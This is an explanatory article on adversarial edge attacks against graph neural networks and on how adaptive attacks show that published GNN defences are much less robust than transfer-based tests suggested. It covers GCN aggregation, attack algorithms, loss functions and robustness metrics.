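# Why robust graph neural network defences can give a false sense of security against adaptive attacks

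## Graph neural networks and attacks on their edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that send each other money, or people who are friends. It classifies an item by combining the item's own description with those of the items linked to it. The links usually make the classification more accurate, but an attacker who can add or remove a few of them can change how the model classifies an item without touching the item itself.

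Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, demonstrated edge attacks on graph neural networks, and many proposed defences followed. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 of these defences and found that almost none had been tested against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. They then ran adaptive attacks on seven popular defences, and most did little or no better than an undefended model.

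### Classifying nodes with a GCN

The usual example is a citation network, in which each node is a scientific paper and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Every paper has a label, which is its topic, and a feature vector, a list of numbers recording which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. Node classification is the task of predicting the remaining labels when the model is given only a few. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used 20 labelled papers per topic for training.

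Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard undefended GNN. It takes two inputs. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix $X$ holds the feature vectors, one row per node. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2},$$

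starting from $H^{(0)}=X$. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so that its own features count too. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of neighbours plus one, written $\tilde{d}$ below. For a single node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ the formula reads

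$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v\,\tilde{d}_u}}\; h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

A GCN layer transforms the vectors of a node and its neighbours with the same weights, scales each one down according to the degrees of the two nodes involved, and adds them up. This combining step is called aggregation, and here it is roughly a weighted average. The usual model stacks two layers and converts the output into class probabilities, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away. The scaling factors depend only on the degrees, so a neighbour on an unrelated topic counts as much as one of the same degree on the node's own topic.

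Averaging features over linked nodes works well when those nodes tend to share a class, a property called homophily. In a citation graph, for example, papers mostly cite others on their own topic. The words of one paper are a noisy clue to its topic, and averaging over several papers on the same topic removes some of the noise. It also mixes the features of unlabelled papers with those of labelled papers nearby. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer network that ignored the edges reached 55.9% accuracy on this task, compared with 79.8% for a two-layer GCN.

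Two citation networks, Cora ML and Citeseer, dominate the research on defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues used these versions, measuring homophily as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class:

| | Cora ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,485 | 2,110 |
| Edges | 5,069 | 3,668 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 |
| Average degree | 4.08 | 3.48 |
| Homophily | 0.804 | 0.736 |

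A typical paper in Cora ML has four neighbours, of which about three share its topic. The graph that Zügner and colleagues called Cora-ML is a different one, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, so results on the two are not directly comparable. Both graphs are tiny, and many defences do not run on anything much larger. The vulnerability extends to large graphs too. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) successfully attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes.

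### Two edges that change a prediction

For example, a one-layer GCN might classify papers by topic, as either theory or neural networks. Its trained weights could give each paper a score by adding one for every word typical of theory and subtracting one for every word typical of neural networks. The model then aggregates the scores as above and predicts "theory" if the result is positive.

The target paper is about theory and scores +1. Its three neighbours score +2, +1 and 0. Each neighbour also has three neighbours, so every $\tilde{d}$ is 4 and every scaling factor is $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 4}=1/4$. The result is $(1+2+1+0)/4 = 1$, and the model correctly classifies the paper as "theory".

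An attacker now links the target to two papers on neural networks, each with a score of −3 and three neighbours of its own. The target's $\tilde{d}$ rises from 4 to 6, and that of each new neighbour from 4 to 5. The factor on the target's own score becomes 1/6, on the old neighbours $1/\sqrt{24}\approx 0.204$, and on the new ones $1/\sqrt{30}\approx 0.183$:

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(1) + 0.204\,(2+1+0) + 0.183\,(-3-3) \approx 0.17 + 0.61 - 1.10 = -0.32.$$

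The prediction is now "neural networks", even though the attacker changed none of the target paper's words and removed none of its three original edges. One added edge would not have been enough, since it leaves the result at about 0.27. The attack succeeded because the attacker picked papers with extreme scores, and an extreme value can shift an average without limit. The added edges also reduced the weight of the original ones, because the factors shrink as the degree grows.

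Real GCNs can be more fragile than this. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change only one edge per target on the Cora citation network. Each of six published attack methods made the GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of the targets, all of which it had classified correctly before the attack.

Edge attacks do their damage by reducing homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) proves that an effective edge attack on a homophilous graph always lowers its homophily, by adding edges between classes or removing edges within them. Consistent with this, in Zügner and Günnemann (2019), *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, 71.4% of the attack's changes to a citation network were new edges between papers of different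 classes.

Adding edges between classes at random does little damage. Zügner and Günnemann tested a baseline that randomly added cross-class edges and deleted same-class ones, with full knowledge of the true labels. Changes amounting to 5% of the edges raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 18.0%. Their own method, with the same budget and no access to the test labels, raised it to 24.5%. The damage depends heavily on which edges the attacker chooses, and this causes most of the difficulty in testing a defence.

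### The attacker's problem

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed, while a poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning the realistic case for citation networks because training there is usually transductive, meaning that the training graph already contains the test nodes but not their labels. A new graph therefore requires training a new model. Evasion suits inductive learning, where the training graph lacks the test nodes.

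The same edge changes can have very different effects depending on whether a model is trained before or after they are made. Zügner and Günnemann used a poisoning attack to alter a quarter of the edges in their version of Cora-ML. The accuracy of a GCN trained on the clean graph fell only from 85% to 83% on the altered graph, while that of a GCN trained on the altered graph fell below 50%.

Attacks can also be local or global. A local attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy across all test nodes with one shared budget. A local attacker does not have to change the target's own edges, because *message passing*, the exchange of information between neighbours, carries the effects of a change further through the graph. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that one well-chosen edit can shift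 a prediction some distance away. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change how a model classifies another account that he does not control.

Some limit is necessary, or the attacker could replace the whole graph. The budget $\Delta$ is the number of edges the attacker may add or remove. If $A'$ is the altered adjacency matrix, the constraint is

$$\lVert A' - A \rVert_0 \le 2\Delta,$$

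where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that differ. The factor of two is there because each undirected edge fills two entries of the matrix. Researchers usually state a global budget as a share of all edges and a local one as a share of the target's degree, so the attacker in the worked example spent 67%. Zügner and colleagues added a further condition, that the altered graph keep almost the same distribution of degrees, to make the tampering hard to spot. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped it, partly because it had turned out to hamper attackers very little.

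For evasion, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{A':\ \lVert A'-A\rVert_0 \le 2\Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta}(A',X),\,y\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta'}(A,X),\,y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y$ holds the labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ measures how wrong the predictions are. In a local attack it can be the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the true class; once that difference is positive, the node is misclassified. The weights come from the clean graph $A$ and do not move. Poisoning replaces $A$ with $A'$ in the training problem as well:

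$$\max_{A':\ \lVert A'-A\rVert_0 \le 2\Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X),\,y\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta'}(A',X),\,y\big).$$

Changing edges before training puts one optimisation inside another. To learn exactly what a set of edge changes would achieve, the attacker has to train a model on the altered graph.

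Attackers cannot feasibly check every possible set of edge changes in either case. Cora ML has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, and an attacker can add or remove an edge between any pair, so there are about 4.8 trillion ways to change just two edges. A global budget of 5% allows 253 changes, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 1,100 digits. Attackers therefore search approximately, by following gradients or picking one edge at a time, and they generally cannot tell whether they have found the most damaging set of changes.

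### Upper and lower bounds

A model's robustness at a given budget is its accuracy under the worst change within that budget. An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If an attacker finds a change that brings accuracy down to 70%, the worst case is 70% or lower, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Certificates give a lower bound. Each one proves that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction, so if certificates cover 40% of the test nodes and the model classifies those nodes correctly, accuracy under attack cannot fall below 40%. In this example, the model's robustness is between 40% and 70%.

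A researcher who tests a defence only by attacking it gets just an upper bound on its robustness, and a weak attack can leave that bound far too high. In the worked example, an attacker who linked the target to two more theory papers could truthfully report that the prediction survived a change of 67% of the target's degree, even though the model would be exactly as fragile as before. This is also why Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend testing with an attacker who has full access to the model, even if few real attackers would have it.

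### The model that ignores the graph

The natural baseline for a defended model's accuracy under attack is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper from its own words alone. A GCN reduces to an MLP when the graph has no edges, because setting $A=0$ in the formula above makes $\hat{A}$ the identity matrix, so each node is averaged only with itself. Edge attacks cannot affect an MLP. In the worked example, it classifies the target as "theory" from the target's own score of +1, however many edges the attacker adds.

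Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, measured both models on Cora ML under global attacks aimed directly at the model. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Share of edges changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 |
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The GCN starts 20 points ahead of the MLP but loses that lead at an attack budget between 10% and 20%. Local attacks, which concentrate on one node, do far more damage. The MLP correctly classified 72.6% of the nodes that Hou and colleagues targeted. The GCN's accuracy on those nodes was 82.7% before the attack, 40.7% once the attacker could change a fifth of each target's edges, and 2.7% at a budget equal to the target's degree.

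If a defended GNN's accuracy falls below the MLP's at some attack budget, it would be better to discard the graph and use the MLP at that budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues use this comparison in their summary score for global attacks, the relative area under the curve (RAUC). They plot accuracy against budget and take the area between that curve and the MLP's flat line, stopping where the two meet. They then rescale the area so that 0% means no better than an MLP and 100% means perfect accuracy. This comparison works only for attacks on edges, because an attacker who can edit the words of a paper can fool an MLP too.

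## What makes an attack adaptive

Designers of graph defences have mostly tested them with attacks computed on a different model. They train an ordinary GCN, search for edge changes that damage it, and then give the changed graph to the defended model. This is a transfer attack. If $f_{\text{GCN}}$ is the ordinary model and $f_D$ the defended one, the edge changes come from

$$A'_{\text{transfer}} \approx \arg\max_{A':\ \lVert A'-A\rVert_0 \le 2\Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\text{GCN}}(A',X),\,y\big),$$

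and the designers report the accuracy of $f_D$ on $A'_{\text{transfer}}$. In an adaptive attack, $f_D$ takes the place of $f_{\text{GCN}}$ in this formula, and the attacker uses knowledge of how the defence works to solve the maximisation well.

The usual definition comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an attack as adaptive if the attacker constructs it after the defence has been completely specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the threat model, which is the stated set of conditions, such as the budget and what the attacker may know. If the designer then changes the defence, the attacker has to account for the change.

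For example, a defence might delete every edge between two papers that have no words in common. In the earlier worked example, an attacker flipped a prediction by linking a theory paper to two papers on neural networks. If neither shares a word with the theory paper, the defence deletes both edges and the prediction does not change. An adaptive attacker knows the rule and picks two neural network papers that do share a word with the theory paper. This attack uses the same budget and is no more sophisticated, but the defence no longer helps because it keeps both edges.

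### White-box, strong and gradient attacks

People often confuse adaptive attacks with white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model and its weights. An attacker with that access can still run an attack that ignores the defence. An adaptive attack can also work with little access. The brute-force attack described below needs only the defended model's outputs, but it is adaptive because the attacker tests every change on that model.

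A strong attack need not be adaptive, because an attack's strength depends on the model it is used against. For their non-adaptive global tests, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks on a GCN and transferred the most damaging one at each budget to the defences. This was a tougher test than most designers had used, but none of the attacks took the defence into account. An adaptive attack can also be weak if the attacker carries it out badly.

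The hardest case to classify is a standard gradient attack run unchanged on the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues count it as adaptive but warn that it may be weak. It targets the right model but uses no knowledge of how the defence works. Sometimes that is enough, and they needed little more for RGCN, a defence that represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector. With other defences, the gradients are zero, unstable or misleading. If the attack then fails, the tester cannot tell whether no damaging edges exist or the gradients failed to reveal them.

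It is therefore hard to tell from an algorithm's name whether a test was adaptive. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, when the designers of a graph defence wrote only that they had used PGD, they almost certainly meant PGD on an ordinary GCN. Similarly, the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that adaptive attacks on image models mostly use the same tools as conventional ones, but aim to circumvent a specific defence.

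### The lesson from image classification

Image researchers had learned this over several years of broken defences. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting such images. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them, and Carlini and Wagner broke all ten by using knowledge of each method to choose a suitable attack loss.

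A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which supposedly withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design gives a gradient attack no useful direction to follow. Their attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially.

Some of the designers had built attacks for their own defences. One defence encoded each pixel's brightness as a string of ones and zeros, which ordinary gradients cannot pass through. Its designers' special attack on this encoding left the model with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced accuracy to 0% under the same limit on changes to the image. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many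 random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging gradients over random samples, which reduced accuracy from the designers' reported 32.8% to 0%.

Adaptive testing then became normal for image defences, but defences that passed it could still be broken. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of defences tested adaptively by their designers had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, although almost all had already passed adaptive tests. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single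 strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Researchers had rarely tested graph defences with adaptive attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues named only two defences whose designers had done so, and their attacks did more damage to both than the designers' attacks had.

### How the attacks search for edges

Attacks on graphs differ mainly in how they search the enormous number of possible edge changes. Most can be used in either a transfer test or an adaptive test, depending on which model the attacker runs them on.

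The simplest is the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA). The attacker treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as a number that can vary continuously, and computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to each entry. For a pair of nodes without an edge, a positive gradient suggests that adding one would help the attack. For an existing edge, a negative gradient suggests removing it. Both cases fit in one score,

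$$s_{uv} = (1-2A_{uv})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A_{uv}},$$

and the attacker flips the $\Delta$ pairs with the highest scores all at once. This takes a single gradient computation, so it is very fast. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and an edge is either there or not. In the worked example, the target's result starts at 1 and its gradient with respect to either new edge is about −0.91. The attacker would therefore expect two edges to bring the result down to −0.81, when the true value is −0.32. The gradient misses how the scaling factors keep shrinking as the degrees grow.

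Greedy attacks reduce this error by flipping one edge at a time and recomputing the scores after each flip. Nettack, the local attack that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, works this way on a simplified GCN. Removing the nonlinear function $\sigma$ between the two layers turns the whole model into

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W,$$

where $Z$ holds the class scores and $W$ combines the weights of both layers. With this formula the attacker can cheaply compute how a candidate flip would change the target's scores. The weights can come from a specially trained model or from the defended one, but the formula contains nothing about the defence unless the attacker adds it.

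Greedy Brute Force does without the simplified model. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed it for local attacks:

1. List every possible edge flip that involves the target or one of its neighbours.
2. Run the defended model once for each of these flips, and keep the flip that raises the attack loss most.
3. Repeat from the changed graph until the model misclassifies the target or the budget runs out.

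For a target with four neighbours in Cora ML, the attack runs the model about 12,400 times per flip. It needs no gradients, and it is adaptive for any defence because every choice depends on how the defended model behaves. It was the most effective local attack in the study, and PGD and Nettack rarely beat it. Because it is greedy, it can still miss a pair of edges that do damage only in combination.

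PGD, short for projected gradient descent, lets the attacker revise earlier choices. It has three parts:

- Relaxation. Every pair of nodes gets a number $P_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of flipping that pair. The model runs on a graph with fractional edges, where a pair without an edge has weight $P_{uv}$ and an existing edge has weight $1-P_{uv}$. In each step the attacker moves all these numbers a little in the direction that raises the attack loss.
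- Projection. After a step the numbers may add up to more than the budget. The attacker then subtracts the same amount from all of them, sets any negative values to zero and caps the rest at 1, choosing the amount so that the total equals the budget. With a budget of one edge and three candidates at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the amount is 0.25, which leaves 0.65, 0.35 and 0.
- Sampling. At the end the attacker needs a graph with whole edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues drew 100 random graphs according to the probabilities, all within the budget, and kept the one with the highest attack loss.

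An attack optimised on the relaxed graph may fail on the real one, because many small fractional edges can cause a model to make errors that no small set of whole edges causes.

PGD also needs a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Such an attack takes about 20 GB on a graph of 19,717 nodes. For the graph of 111 million nodes that Geisler and colleagues attacked in 2021, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 49 petabytes. Their method, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on one random block of pairs at a time. The attacker runs PGD steps on the block, discards the pairs whose probability has fallen to zero, and replaces them with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is still above zero, the attacker discards the lowest-ranked half instead. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops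 replacing pairs and fine-tunes those that remain.

Memory use then depends on the block size, not the number of possible edges. Most node pairs in a large graph never enter the block, but this mattered little. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as much damage as full PGD. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, about the accuracy of an MLP on the same graph.

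### Differentiating through training

The attacks so far assume fixed weights. For poisoning, an attacker can simply take the edges from an evasion attack and hope that they still do damage after the model has trained on them. The alternative is to compute how each edge affects the training itself. If training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ from initial weights $\theta_0$, the final weights are

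$$\theta_T(A') = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_{k-1}}(A',X),\,y\big).$$

Every training update depends on the graph, so the final weights do too. The attacker applies the chain rule back through all $T$ training steps to get the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta_T(A')}(A',X),\,y\big)$ with respect to each edge. This gradient, called the meta-gradient, includes both the edge's direct effect on the predictions and its indirect effect through the weights.

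Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2019, is the greedy version. The attacker computes the meta-gradient, flips the best edge, and retrains the model on the changed graph before choosing the next edge. Mujkanovic and colleagues combined meta-gradients with PGD in Meta-PGD. At each step, the attacker trains the model on the relaxed graph, updates all the flip probabilities at once, and projects them back to the budget. After the last step, the attacker samples whole edges.

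Meta-PGD often did more damage than Metattack because it can undo early decisions, but it can get stuck when it starts from the unchanged graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues got around this by starting from a changed graph that had already worked against another model. A transferred attack is therefore a useful first step towards an adaptive one.

### Choosing what to maximise

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy cannot follow its gradient, because accuracy changes in jumps as predictions flip. Many attackers instead used a smoother substitute, the cross-entropy loss from training. For one node this is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true class. If the model already misclassifies a node and an attack lowers $p_y$ from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 but accuracy stays the same.

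Cross-entropy has a serious flaw as the loss for a global attack with a small budget. It is steepest for nodes with a low $p_y$, the probability the model assigns to the true class, so the attack concentrates on nodes that the model already gets wrong. In some runs by Geisler and colleagues, accuracy dropped at first and then recovered almost to its original level, while cross-entropy rose throughout. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and cross-entropy does not meet this condition.

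A better starting point is the loss mentioned earlier for local attacks, the score of the best wrong class minus that of the true class. Researchers call it the logit margin,

$$m = \max_{c\neq y} z_c - z_y,$$

where $z_c$ is the model's raw score, or logit, for class $c$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. The margin works well for a local attack, where there is only one margin to push above zero. In a global attack, however, the average margin over all nodes has the same problem as cross-entropy, because it keeps rising as a wrong prediction gets worse. Geisler and colleagues proposed averaging $\tanh(m)$ instead. The function $\tanh$ flattens out towards −1 and 1 and is steepest at zero, so most of the possible gain comes from nodes close to changing class.

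Suppose an attacker has two target nodes and can change one edge. The model already misclassifies node 1, with a margin of 1, and correctly classifies node 2, with a margin of −0.5. One possible edge would raise the margin of node 1 to 4, and another would raise that of node 2 to 0.5. With two classes, the average losses are:

| | Margins | Cross-entropy | Margin | Tanh margin | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
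| Before the attack | 1, −0.5 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Edge that affects node 1 | 4, −0.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Edge that affects node 2 | 1, 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 2 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy or the average margin picks the first edge and causes no new errors, while an attacker who uses the tanh margin picks the second and causes one.

Geisler and colleagues found that ignoring a node once the model misclassifies it works for greedy attacks but causes trouble in PGD. The ignored node no longer contributes a gradient that increases the weights of its edges, while the projection keeps subtracting from them at every step. The weights shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again, and the attack oscillates. The tanh margin avoids this because it still rises steeply just past the decision boundary and flattens out only once the model gets a node wrong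 by a wide margin.

The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Geisler and colleagues ran the same greedy gradient attack on an undefended GCN with different losses, each time changing a number of edges equal to 10% of the total in their version of Cora ML. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 73.6% with cross-entropy, 69.6% with the average margin and 65.3% with the tanh margin. A tester who used only cross-entropy would have found about half the drop in accuracy that the tanh margin produced.

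### A recipe for adaptive attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues condensed their experience with seven defences into six steps:

1. Understand how the defence works. It may edit the graph before the model sees it, change the training, or change the architecture, and each calls for a different attack.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses. Try edge changes that damaged a related model, and try an attack that needs no gradients, such as Greedy Brute Force.
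3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model. FGA is quick enough for early experiments, and PGD can follow. For poisoning, meta-gradients almost always beat edges borrowed from an evasion attack.
4. Fix the gradients. If part of the defence blocks or destabilises them, change its settings, replace it with a smooth substitute, or leave it out during the search.
5. Choose a suitable loss, such as the logit margin for a local attack and the tanh margin for a global one.
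6. Tune the attack's own settings, including the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimiser. Metattack, for instance, sometimes grew stronger when they replaced the popular optimiser Adam with plain gradient descent.

In the fourth step, the attacker searches on a model that lacks part of the defence. The test is still fair because the attacker uses this simplified model only to find candidate edges, and then measures accuracy on the complete defence. A bad simplification therefore leads to a weak attack and cannot make the defence look worse than it is. Athalye and colleagues used a more cautious version for images, running the real defence forwards to get its prediction and using the smooth substitute only to compute gradients backwards. In two of their cases, using the substitute in both directions worked far less well or not at all.

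An attack that works on one trained copy of a model may fail on another that started from different random weights. This matters for poisoning because the model has to be retrained. In such cases, Mujkanovic and colleagues trained several copies and picked one at random for each PGD step, so that the edges had to work on all of them.

A first working attack took about half an hour for one defence that filters edges and three days for another that compresses the adjacency matrix. Breaking one of the remaining defences required combining several tricks. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it first.

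### What transfer attacks can and cannot show

Transfer attacks have advantages. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, computed their attacks on an ordinary GCN so that every model in the comparison would face the same changed edges, and so that no defence could look good merely by blocking gradients, since the attack doesn't use the defence's gradients. Real attackers also rarely know the model and its data in full, so an attack prepared on a substitute may be closer to what a deployed system will encounter.

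A transfer attack still does not test the worst case. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on robustness, and there is no guarantee that the bound is close to the true value. The attacker chose $A'_{\text{transfer}}$ because it degrades a GCN's performance. A defence may do well on it because the defence is robust, or only because its weaknesses differ from a GCN's.

Using the same edges to attack every model also makes the comparison less fair than it looks, because those edges may be close to the worst case for one model and nearly harmless to another. In the 2020 tests, transferred Nettack edges failed to fool an ordinary GCN on 18% of targets in Cora ML. They failed on 64% for SVD-GCN, a defence that keeps only the main patterns of the adjacency matrix, which was about as often as for the best version of Geisler and colleagues' own proposed method. Geisler and colleagues pointed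 out that SVD-GCN was designed specifically to resist Nettack. Later adaptive attacks broke it almost completely.

The most effective attacks in the 2022 study also differed between defences. Adding edges to nodes that already had many worked particularly well against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was unusually effective against three other defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues think it unlikely that any one set of changes could defeat every defence.

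Blocked gradients are a real concern, but a tester can still attack the defended model by using a gradient-free attack or the fourth step of the recipe. For attackers with limited knowledge, a transfer test can support the claim that a defence withstands certain attacks prepared on a GCN, but this claim is much weaker than robustness to any change within the budget.

Testers can still use transfer attacks to reject a defence with little effort. Mujkanovic and colleagues published the perturbed graphs from their attacks so that others could test new models on them. If even one of these graphs eliminates a defence's advantage over a GCN, the defence is not robust in the worst case. If the defence withstands all of them, the tester still has to design an attack specifically for it.

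## How much robustness earlier tests overstated

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the same defences on the same graphs with both transferred and adaptive attacks, so the gap between the two results estimates how far a transfer test overstates robustness.

### The seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted the 49 defences in their survey by what each one changes. Some clean up the graph, some change how the model learns, and some change the architecture, usually the aggregation step. They then picked seven popular defences that cover all three classes:

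| Defence | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Graph, before training | Deletes edges between nodes whose features have too little in common |
| SVD-GCN | Graph, before training | Keeps only the main patterns of the adjacency matrix |
| ProGNN | Graph, during training | Learns a cleaned-up graph together with the model's weights |
| GRAND | Training | Trains on many randomly altered copies of the data and penalises inconsistent predictions |
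| GNNGuard | Architecture | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes |
| RGCN | Architecture | Represents each node by a probability distribution and gives uncertain neighbours less weight |
| SoftMedian | Architecture | Replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median |

They fixed this list before running any experiment. If they had attacked twenty defences and reported only the seven that broke, readers could have inferred little about the other thirteen. Seven popular defences are still not a random sample of 49, and the list notably omits adversarial training, in which an attacker makes new changes to the training graphs at every step.

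Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) studied the omitted class a year later in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*. They found that earlier results had overstated robustness here too. One method owed most of its apparent gains to a flaw in the test, which let information about the clean test nodes leak into training. Adversarial training did help after they removed the flaw and switched to a more flexible architecture. In one comparison on Cora-ML, it reduced the drop in accuracy under attack to about a quarter of the drop with standard training.

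### How the study measured robustness

The experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each graph into training, validation and test nodes. Global attackers could change up to 15% of all edges, or 760 edges in Cora ML. Local attacks had 120 target nodes per split, and attackers could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. A typical paper has four edges, so an attacker could remove all four and add four new ones. The experiments covered both evasion and poisoning.

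Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned the settings of every defence and of the baseline GCN. A badly tuned baseline makes any defence look good, and in much of the earlier literature, researchers had tuned the GCN less carefully than the defence they were testing.

The evaluation ran several attacks on each model and kept the lowest accuracy at each budget. Suppose one attack lowers accuracy to 78% at a small budget and 66% at a large one, while another lowers it to 75% and 70%. The model's curve then runs through 75% and 66%. Each attack gives an upper bound on robustness, so the lowest accuracy is the tightest bound available from these attacks.

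To compare whole curves, the study used the area under them. If $a(b)$ is accuracy at budget $b$ and $b_{\max}$ is the largest budget, the plain score is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{b_{\max}}\int_0^{b_{\max}} a(b)\,db,$$

which is just the average accuracy over all budgets. For global attacks they used RAUC, the relative score described earlier. In symbols it is

$$\text{RAUC} = \frac{1}{b_{\max}\,(1-a_{\text{MLP}})}\int_0^{b^*}\big(a(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

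Here $b^*$ is the budget at which the curve drops to the MLP's accuracy $a_{\text{MLP}}$, or $b_{\max}$ if it never does.

Take an invented defence, with an MLP that reaches 65% on the same graph:

| Share of edges changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a transfer attack | 85% | 81% | 77% | 73% |
| Accuracy under an adaptive attack | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% |

A perfect model would stay 35 points above the MLP over the whole range, an area of $15\times 35=525$. Under the transfer attack, the defence starts 20 points above the MLP and ends 8 points above it, an average of 14 points. The area is therefore $15\times 14=210$, and the RAUC is $210/525=40\%$. Under the adaptive attack, the curve meets the MLP's line at a budget of 10%. The part of the curve beyond 10% doesn't count, so the area is a triangle of $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10\times 20=100$ and the RAUC is $100/525\approx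 19\%$.

In this example the RAUC falls by more than half, while the plain AUC falls only from 79% to 70%, so a large percentage fall in the relative score can correspond to a fairly modest loss of accuracy. The RAUC also depends on how well the tester trained the MLP, because a poor MLP lowers the baseline that every other model is compared with.

RAUC would be of little use for local attacks. Hou and colleagues measured accuracy on single targets and found that a GCN drops far below the MLP once the attacker can change a fifth of the target's edges, so RAUC would discard nearly the whole curve.

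### What the adaptive attacks found

Switching from transferred to adaptive attacks lowered the robustness score by 40% on average. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases, and with only five splits, the test could easily have missed a real drop in some of the others. The transferred attacks were already stronger than those most defence designers had used, so the designers' original reports probably overstated robustness by even more.

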